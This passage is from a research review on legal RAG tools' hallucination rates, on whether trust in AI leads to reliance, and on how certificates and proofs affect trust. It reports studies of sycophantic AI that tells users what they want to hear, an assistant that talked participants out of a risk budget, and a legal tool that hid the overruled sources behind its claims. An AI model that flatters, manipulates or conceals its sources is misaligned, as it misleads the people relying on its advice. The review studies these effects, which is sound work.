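Legal publishers offer a demanding test of governed data. They maintain large databases of statutes and court decisions, and their editors flag cases that later courts have overruled. Their AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided invented answers by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

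Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those promises with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools would fail. The set included bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, a broader definition of error than the invented cases lawyers usually worry about. They counted missing, irrelevant or uncited answers as incomplete. They graded by hand, and an independent grader agreed with them on 85% of a sample.

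| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Wrong | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of wrong answers:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The causes overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports from the same study that GPT-4, without a legal database, was wrong on 43% of the questions. All three tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, partly because they answered less often. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI had the most tightly curated sources, articles by the company's own lawyers, and left the most questions without a complete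 answer.

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had access to every document needed to answer the questions, so missing data doesn't explain their errors. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in one case. One governance control may also have made errors harder to catch. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, possibly because it suppresses citations to cases that editors have flagged. Magesh and colleagues call this dangerous because it hides the source of the claims most likely to be false.

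The vendors disputed parts of the study. An early version tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and the company objected that it was not meant for general legal research, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Magesh and colleagues answered that the company had refused them access to its Westlaw tool three times. When they later tested that tool, it was wrong about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests and that the study used types of questions customers rarely ask. His reply doesn't include the questions or grades behind the 90%, but his point about question types is fair, since Magesh and colleagues say their error rates are not estimates for everyday use. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds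 Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presented the results as a victory over its rival.

These rates are for products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released successors, CoCounsel and Protégé. Later tests used different questions, so they can't show how much the original error rates have changed.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis features that compare laws across all 50 states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's feature scored 58% and Lexis's 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the paper's researchers had helped build, scored 83%. It keeps each provision's place in the legal code and attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references, much as a semantic layer does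 for a database. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to cut the context they supplied to fit Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query.

The evaluation company Vals AI tested three legal tools and ChatGPT on 210 questions. Each answered about 80% accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal tools scored higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, by 76% to 70%. In that test, specialist databases improved citations but not accuracy. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

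In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight combinations of search method and language model on the same two legal texts, the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. With GPT-5, the newest model they used, changing only the search method raised the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 20% to 36% for the data protection law and from 8% to 22% for the civil code. Users still have to check what such tools produce. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a US federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking unconfirmed propositions from a Westlaw AI tool.

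### What governed data buys

The evidence is strongest for definitions. They can raise accuracy by around 20 percentage points when questions depend on a company's own conventions, and bring it close to 100% on questions that someone has modelled in advance. Most of these tests come from companies that sell the definitions software, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a model can't reliably infer a convention that nobody has written down.

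There is much less evidence that cleaner records make answers more accurate. None of these tests compared correct records with faulty ones, so the expected benefit rests on calculations like the one at the start of this section. Afane and colleagues do show that authoritative data can be wrong. Their answer key was a US Department of Labor compilation that takes federal attorneys more than six months to produce. Many of STARA's apparent errors turned out to be laws the attorneys had missed, and correcting for these raised its score from 83% to 92%. The compilation was therefore wrong on roughly nine questions in every hundred, and an assistant that copied it perfectly would have repeated those errors.

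AI systems that use governed data still make retrieval and reasoning errors, and still get questions that no definition covers. Many of these errors are hard to spot. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to learn that the court ruled the opposite of what the AI reported.

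## Experiments on whether trust turns into reliance

Someone has to act on an AI's answer before it can help or, if it looks right but is wrong, do harm. Vendors expect trust to determine whether people act. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust an AI and then observing whether they take its advice.

### The standard design

In most of these experiments, as in Schemmer and colleagues' work, people answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They also rate their trust in the AI at some point. Psychologists developed the before-and-after sequence to study how people take advice from one another, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it.

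Reliance in this design means switching to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. A few experiments show participants the advice from the start, which makes it harder to tell whether they relied on it or would have given the same answer anyway.

The timing of the trust question also matters, because a decision can affect a rating given after it. Someone who has just followed an AI's advice may say they trusted it in order to seem consistent. Asking for the rating before the decision avoids this problem.

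### Trust before a decision

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants to rate their trust in an AI assistant throughout a series of 30 problems. Graduates answered school science questions with two options and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors chose among four diagnoses based on a patient's age, sex and symptoms, and were right 74% of the time without help. The simulated assistant gave an answer and a confidence score. One version stated its confidence accurately and was right 71% of the time, while the other overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

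After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem, but only when the participant and the assistant disagreed on that problem. The comparison included 30 graduates with each version of the assistant and 20 doctors with the accurate version.

| Behaviour in the next disagreement | Correlation with trust in the three groups |
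|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Switching when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Not switching when the AI was right (under-reliance) | −0.74 to −0.90 |

Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. If trust caused these differences, a governance signal that increased trust would lead distrustful doctors to reject fewer correct diagnoses, but it would also lead already trusting doctors to accept more wrong ones.

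### Why correlations over grouped data look stronger

A correlation of 0.95 is very high for human behaviour, and much of that is due to how Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it. They pooled the decisions of everyone in a group, calculated one switching rate for each trust rating, and correlated the ratings with those rates. This averaging removes nearly all the variation among people, and among one person's decisions, at the same level of trust.

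Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 80% at a rating of 10, that people are spread evenly across the ratings, and that each person's trust stays constant. With plenty of data, the same behaviour gives three very different correlations:

| What the researcher correlates with trust | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The switching rate at each trust rating | 1.00 |
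| Each person's switching rate over eight decisions | 0.76 |
| Each single decision | 0.38 |

Trust accounts for only about 14% of the variation in individual decisions. The grouped correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Given enough data, it would still be 1.00 if the chance of switching rose only from 49% to 51%. It shows that switching rises steadily with trust, but not how well a particular manager's trust predicts their decision.

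Pooling also mixes differences in trust between people with changes in each person's trust over the 30 problems. A company that introduces a certificate hopes to change the trust of its existing staff, so only the changes within a person are directly relevant to the vendors' claim. Srinivasan and Thomason also calculated averages for each person, but these varied widely because some people made very few decisions at a given level of trust.

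### An assistant that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an assistant could counteract too little or too much trust. When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added a short argument for its answer. Under-reliance at those moments fell by 13–31%, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10–19%. When trust was above 8, the assistant added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance then fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20%.

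Giving the same arguments on every problem worked less well. Doctors who always saw a supporting argument made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Making highly trusting participants wait ten seconds before deciding also helped, even though it gave them no new information. Showing distrustful participants a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test on the science questions with 30 people in each condition:

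| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions right, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These measures gave people a reason or time to reconsider, and people made better decisions, though none of the measures was meant to raise trust. The size of the gains is less certain because the comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust. An assistant that behaves differently may change who reaches those moments, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

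Using the method at work would also be harder. The assistant needs to know how much the user trusts it, and the researchers' estimates from earlier interactions had a correlation of about 0.5 at best with the trust ratings people gave. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas the broadband company's sales manager waits three months to see which customers leave.

### Trust and the use of evidence

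*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which compared individuals, found a weaker link between trust and reliance. In the study, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with an AI that was wrong about four of them. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the verdict, so some who used it may have agreed with it anyway.

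People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the differences between people in how often they used the verdicts. More trusting people also said they based decisions less often on the documents, which could have shown them the AI was wrong (correlation −0.29). The same pattern appears in surveys of AI users.

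Sun worked on the fact-checking study and reprints it as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), so the matching figures there aren't a replication. The thesis adds that participants used the AI's verdict on 50% of claims when they drew on the documents and on 64% when they didn't.

The correlation of 0.425 has two problems. People answered the trust questionnaire after the task, and some of its ten statements are about reliance itself, such as whether they "would not hesitate to use the information" the AI supplied. Part of the correlation is therefore between what people had just done and what they said they would do. Because of those statements, Sun's thesis renames the scale "subjective reliance".

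The reported figures also conflict. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and they report correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and following the AI. Those could combine into the positive overall correlation of 0.425 only if the groups had very different averages. But average trust ranged only from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and average use of the AI's verdict only from 52% to 58%. The three negative figures average −0.29, which is also the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they may belong to that comparison. If so, they don't contradict the 0.425.

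### Trust in competence

People can trust an AI because they think it is capable or because they feel comfortable relying on it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured these separately as competent trust and emotional trust. They told 407 people in the UK that a fictional city planned to build a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks. Participants approved or rejected that budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

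Between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Some versions used praise and emojis, and some explained the issue through the participant's job or hobbies. Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust or decisions.

Participants who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to side with it, while emotional trust did not predict their decisions. The association with perceived competence was modest (standardised coefficient 0.209) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but followed it more. If the result for competence holds up, making an assistant friendlier would do little to make people act on its advice unless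 it also seemed more capable.

The experiment can't show whether people were right to follow the assistant, because the budget question had no correct answer. All participants talked to an assistant, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just from thinking again. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so Yazan and colleagues don't claim that trust caused the decisions.

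### Asking for advice and letting the AI act

People may be willing to consult an AI that they would not allow to act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on each of eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The researchers had measured each participant's values and used them to design the advisers. One adviser's recommendations and reasons both matched the participant's values, another matched only in its recommendations, and the third matched only in its reasons.

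When participants chose whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite course (40% of choices). The adviser that matched them on both got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. The preference for an adviser that disagreed with them faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks. On those tasks they could also refuse all three:

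| What the AI would do | Choices that refused every adviser |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for the participant to review | 27% |
| Act on the participant's behalf | 38% |

The comparison between the AI giving advice and the AI acting is the most informative, because participants considered the same six tasks for both, whereas the drafting tasks were different. The six tasks included apologising to someone, donating to charity and screening job applicants. Participants refused to let the AI act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions that affected other people (40%).

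The advisers stayed the same across roles, so people's opinions of them can't fully explain why refusals tripled. Giving up the final say seems to have mattered too. A manager might also be willing to ask the assistant which customers are at risk but not to let it send them offers. But the tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues recorded which adviser people chose, not how much they trusted it.

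### Refusing good advice and following distrusted advice

Well before chatbots, psychologists studied the gap between how well algorithms perform and how much people rely on them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to stake their earnings on either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That result fits Park and colleagues' finding that participants refused more often when they would have lost control.

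Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

Later reviews suggest that the task determines which tendency prevails. According to MIT Sloan (2025), *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable than a human and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in predicting a product's sales. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human. Predicting which broadband customers will leave is similar to predicting sales, but deciding what to say to one of them is more personal.

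Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that consumers' resistance depends on the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Both reviews deal largely with preferences and attitudes, which may not match what people do when they receive advice.

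In some recent experiments, people tended to favour AI advice over human advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. People can also rely on an AI they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but used them less, partly because of social barriers to approaching them. Trust in AI therefore probably explains little of what these students do, and raising it would be unlikely to change much.

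### Whether trust causes reliance

Trust and reliance could be correlated even if trust did not cause reliance. People who are bad at a task have good reason both to trust an AI and to doubt themselves, and they might switch to its answer because of the self-doubt rather than the trust. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied this explanation in *Are You Really Sure?*. They argue that overconfident people dismiss correct advice and underconfident people accept wrong advice. When they helped participants judge their own accuracy better, without changing the AI, participants rejected correct advice less often and performed better, but accepted wrong advice as often as before.

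A stronger test is to randomly assign people to conditions that produce different levels of trust, then give everyone equally good advice. Researchers can quote different accuracy figures for the same system, let people see it do well or badly beforehand, or show a certificate to only some participants.

Jones and colleagues randomly assigned an AI assistant's track record. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group, and the students found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and it was right about half the time regardless of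 its track record.

| Assistant's record on four questions | Students who ended up agreeing with it on the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Track record therefore affected reliance, but most students still followed the assistant on the fifth question after it had been wrong on the first four. They had been unsure about that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow this assistant's advice in real life, students gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the assistant that had always been right.

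The track record mattered only when students learned the right answers. Across all the experiments, people who got this feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive. Many workplace decisions, including the sales manager's, are closer to the condition without feedback.

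A randomized experiment can also fail to change trust. Yazan and colleagues randomly varied the assistant's warmth and its references to the participant's background. Neither detectably changed trust, so the experiment couldn't show what effect a change in trust would have had.

Even a manipulation that raises trust may also affect reliance in ways unrelated to trust. Suppose a certificate raises average trust by half a point on a ten-point scale and raises switching by 3 percentage points. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that each point of trust adds 6 percentage points of switching, but only if the certificate affects switching entirely through trust. The certificate might also convince staff that nobody will blame them for following a certified assistant. They would then follow it more often without believing it more likely to be right.

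## Experiments on certificates, seals and proofs

A certificate could change what people say they believe about an AI system, what they say they would do with it, or what they actually do. Most experiments on governance signals measure only the first two. Most also describe an imaginary system that never gives participants any advice, right or wrong, to follow. Such an experiment can show that a certificate raises trust, but not whether the extra trust was warranted.

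### Labels that raised stated trust

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations or route planning. For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate, and rated the same two systems again as if each had earned it.

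| | Rating without label | Gain with label | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 8.4 | 0.48 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 4.6 | 0.27 |

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect when the stakes were high. The gains in points were larger in that case, but the last column, which divides each gain by the spread of individual changes, shows almost no difference for trust. The difference is clearer for willingness to use. Low-stakes ratings also started higher and had less room to rise.

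The design probably overstates all four gains. Participants rated the same systems before and after the label was described to them, so they could easily guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. No comparison group rated the systems twice without the description.

Before the survey, the researchers interviewed 12 people, who worried mostly about what happens to their data. The label addresses that concern, since many of its 35 criteria cover security and data protection. It also has criteria for "reliability", but these cover things like keeping the service running, not how often the AI is right. Some interviewees noticed the gap and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

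De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to only some participants. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI called MyJob decides whom to interview. A simple label certified the AI as trustworthy, and a detailed one also listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, their cognitive trust (whether the system is competent), their affective trust (whether it means well and acts with integrity) and their intention to use such systems.

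| Experiment | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2: 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3: 846 people, mostly in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

Labels raised all three measures in every experiment, but the size of the effect varied widely. The same simple label on the same system had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first. The detailed label's effect on intention was about four times as large in the second experiment as in the third. The third experiment's estimates are the most reliable because it had the most participants and used quotas to approximate the UK population, while the first two recruited through social media and direct messages.

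Even the third experiment may exaggerate how much a label adds. All participants learned that some AI systems have a certificate for trustworthiness, and the comparison group learned that this system did not have one. The difference between the groups therefore includes both the benefit of being certified and the penalty for being uncertified.

The penalty also applied to other systems. People who had seen a certified AI rated a second, uncertified AI about 0.3 points lower on both cognitive trust and intention to use than people who had seen no certificate did. This is useful if uncertified systems really are worse, but it leads people to reject good systems without reason if those systems haven't applied for certification yet.

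In the third experiment, none of the label's effects differed detectably between AI that screens job and university applications and AI that recommends music and television series, although participants saw the screening AI as more consequential. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may treat a label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks.

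The experiments measured intention to use AI rather than actual adoption, although the paper's subtitle says that labels "Increase Adoption through Trust". Participants rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future", but job applicants rarely get to choose whether an employer uses AI. Trust and intention were measured in the same questionnaire and rose together. This fits the idea that trust produced the intention, but a generally favourable impression of the certified system would also have raised both.

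### Certified and mathematically proven robo-advisers

Tausch and colleagues asked participants for an amount of money, which is closer to an action, though the money was imaginary. They recruited 520 people in Germany through an online panel and tested two signals for a robo-adviser, an AI that invests on a client's behalf. The signals were a certificate and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software has a stated property for every possible input. A proof might guarantee, for example, that the adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk, but it can't guarantee a profit. It should be a very informative signal about the property it covers, because the maker of a system that lacks the property can't produce a valid proof.

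Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and could entrust any part of it to an online bank's adviser. The rest would go into an account where inflation and charges would reduce its value. One group read about an AI adviser called FinBot and got no information about quality control. A second group read that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, an organisation Germans know for inspecting cars, and a third read that it had been formally verified. The fourth group read about a human adviser with a professional certificate.

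| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The paper's abstract lists participants' investment budget as €10,000, which is an error, since the abstract also reports median investments of €50,000 and €65,000. The methods section gives the correct figure of €100,000.

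The title asks whether formal verification is "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?" The results support the first half. Neither signal raised trust, reduced mistrust or made FinBot seem more dependable. The second half rests on the median investment, which was €15,000 higher for the verified adviser than for the one with no assurance. But people tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices near the middle can move the median a lot. The averages differ by only about €4,300, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three versions of FinBot in either of their two tests.

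The signals did not make people trust FinBot more, but they did change how well people thought they understood it. Those who read about the proof were the most confident that they knew how FinBot worked and what its limits were, although the description contained little information about either.

Trust predicted investment well, accounting for 24% of the variation in the sums people gave to the three AI advisers. This gives some support to the link between trust and reliance. The vendors' argument failed because the certificate and the proof didn't produce any trust.

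Half the participants then read that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, and dependability ratings averaged 4.91 out of 7 compared with 3.42. The researchers had told both groups that market conditions contributed to the result.

Tausch and colleagues regard this as a problem, because people ignored good evidence of quality and reacted strongly to an outcome that depended partly on luck. But the participants may have been sensible, since neither the certificate nor the proof guaranteed good returns, and a client who mainly wants good returns learns something from five years of them. The experiment can't show whether anyone invested the right amount, because it varied the news about the adviser's results but not the quality of its decisions.

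### Why the results disagree

*In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), reported a second negative result. Seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems, though trust rose when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most, so how much people want a signal is a poor guide to whether they can interpret it.

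**Unknown issuers.** That study suggests that seals fail when people don't know or trust the issuer. Interviews with 16 people who work with AI in Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the Communication Gap*, support this. The two strongest influences on their trust were the credibility of the labelling body and how easy the label was to use. But the issuer can't explain the main disagreement. A certificate from TÜV, one of Germany's best-known testing organisations, did not raise trust in FinBot, while one from an unnamed foundation raised trust by more than half a point in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment. Wischnewski and colleagues' result also didn't come from giving people a reason to trust the issuer. People who trust institutions in general may respond better to seals.

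*Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 people on web shop seals. When a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility, people became sceptical, suspected the website of manipulating them, mistrusted it more and felt less protected. Such suspicion can be justified, as when the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose seals Edelman studied, $200,000 after it let more than 1,000 websites show its seal without adequate checks. Lins and colleagues also argue that earlier research was too favourable to seals because it tended to use famous ones and introduce them positively.

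Martin Adam and colleagues proposed the **trust tipping point** in 2020 to explain why seals help some websites more than others. Tausch and colleagues describe it as a threshold below which labels add trust and above which they don't, while Fischer and colleagues describe labels as working best on moderately trustworthy systems and having less effect at both extremes. These descriptions lead to opposite predictions about a system that people deeply distrust.

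Neither version fits the evidence well. Without any assurance, FinBot scored 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. The uncertified systems in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment scored 4.27 for cognitive trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Both scores are just over halfway up their scales, yet a label raised trust in the third experiment's systems and not in FinBot. This comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ. But within the third experiment, people had less cognitive trust in the high-stakes systems than in the low-stakes ones, and the label raised it by about the same amount for both.

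Weak statistical power is a fair explanation for the robo-adviser study's uncertain investment result, since an experiment with too few people can miss a real effect. With about 130 people per group and such varied answers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least roughly €11,000. The published figures are compatible with anything from verification lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000.

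It doesn't explain the result for trust, where the same calculation gives a range from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.10 on the five-point scale. That range rules out any large benefit. De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment found a rise in cognitive trust of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If verification had raised trust in FinBot by that much, the effect would almost certainly have shown up in groups of this size.

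**Imagined scenarios.** Tausch and colleagues suggest that their participants cared little about quality control because they had nothing to win or lose. That may be so, but participants in the studies with positive results had nothing at stake either, and in the same imaginary scenario, news of a gain or a loss had a large effect on trust. The lack of real stakes therefore doesn't explain why the results differ, but it is a reason to doubt how far any of them apply to work.

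The wording of the labels may be a better explanation. De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment told people that a panel of experts had verified that the certified system met criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked how competent and honest the system was. An attentive reader would rate it higher simply from understanding that message. Tausch and colleagues described their signals more cautiously. People who saw the certified FinBot also read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the description of the proof included a similar warning about what the proof did not cover.

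None of these studies showed the same certificate with and without such a warning, so this remains a guess. If it is right, much of the trust that a label creates comes from the broad wording of its claim. A company could then raise trust most easily by leaving out the limits of its certificate. The broadband company's "verified data" mark would raise the sales manager's trust more without a warning that verified records can still produce bad predictions.

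People read more into a seal than it certifies when its wording allows them to. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 paper in which Richard Houston and Gary Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal certifying an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although the certifier had not examined the products.

### Signals, real advice and actions

To test whether a signal improves reliance, an experiment must let people use an AI and must vary how good it is. Jacovi and colleagues proposed a similar test.

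One experiment tested the effect of a certificate on 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Each person had either a reliable or an unreliable AI, with or without a certificate. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), the certificate raised trust before people used the AI from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected either measure, and trust depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. An unreliable AI disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and that disappointment reduced their trust.

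This pattern helps reconcile the other results. A certificate can influence people while they know nothing else about a system, as in most of the studies that only describe a system to participants, and then lose that influence as they gain experience. But experience corrects trust only if people can tell when the AI has made a mistake. The sales manager, who gets slow and ambiguous feedback, could keep relying on the first impression for much longer.

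When the AI was unreliable, people with the certified version also followed its correct advice more often, a rise in relative AI reliance. OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance, presents this as more appropriate reliance, but that conclusion also requires a figure for relative self-reliance, which its summary doesn't include. These people may also have accepted more wrong answers, as User A did in the earlier example, and an unreliable AI gives more wrong answers to accept.

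Statements about human oversight, such as that a person reviews the output or that a regulator supervises the system, are also governance signals, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. They could reduce checking more than a certificate does, because someone who believes a colleague has already checked an answer has good reason not to check it again.

Governance signals can also be negative. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. They saw either no label or one of three labels of increasing severity. The mildest, a basic disclosure about AI, made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels, which disclosed the sycophancy or its impact, lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the AI's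 advice swayed people.

The drop in trust was too small to show that trust and influence have little to do with each other, as the title could suggest. Even if the 0.425 correlation that Warren and colleagues found between trust and reliance were entirely due to trust increasing reliance, a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in trust would reduce reliance by only about 0.08. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. Since every group used a sycophantic AI, the experiment also can't show whether the labels would have made people less likely to follow good advice.

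Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, replaced the badge with a test result and recorded what people did. For each decision in tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One group knew nothing about the individual systems. A second saw each system's accuracy score, as they might under a law that requires disclosure. A third also saw a data quality score, which indicated how well the system would perform on new cases.

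Without any scores, people delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor. Showing the accuracy score changed which systems they chose but not how often they delegated, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when most systems were poor, partly because people became worse at interpreting the scores.

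This is the clearest case here of a signal that improved reliance without increasing it. Accuracy scores differ between systems, so they help people choose one.

Even with better information, people delegated less than they should have. Those who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues calculate that this cost them around 20% of what they would have earned by delegating everything, and suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

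## Experiments on showing data quality and sources

A company can show staff how accurate its data is or link each answer to a source, so that they can judge the evidence themselves instead of trusting a certificate. This helps only if staff look at the evidence and act differently when it is bad.

### Showing people the training data

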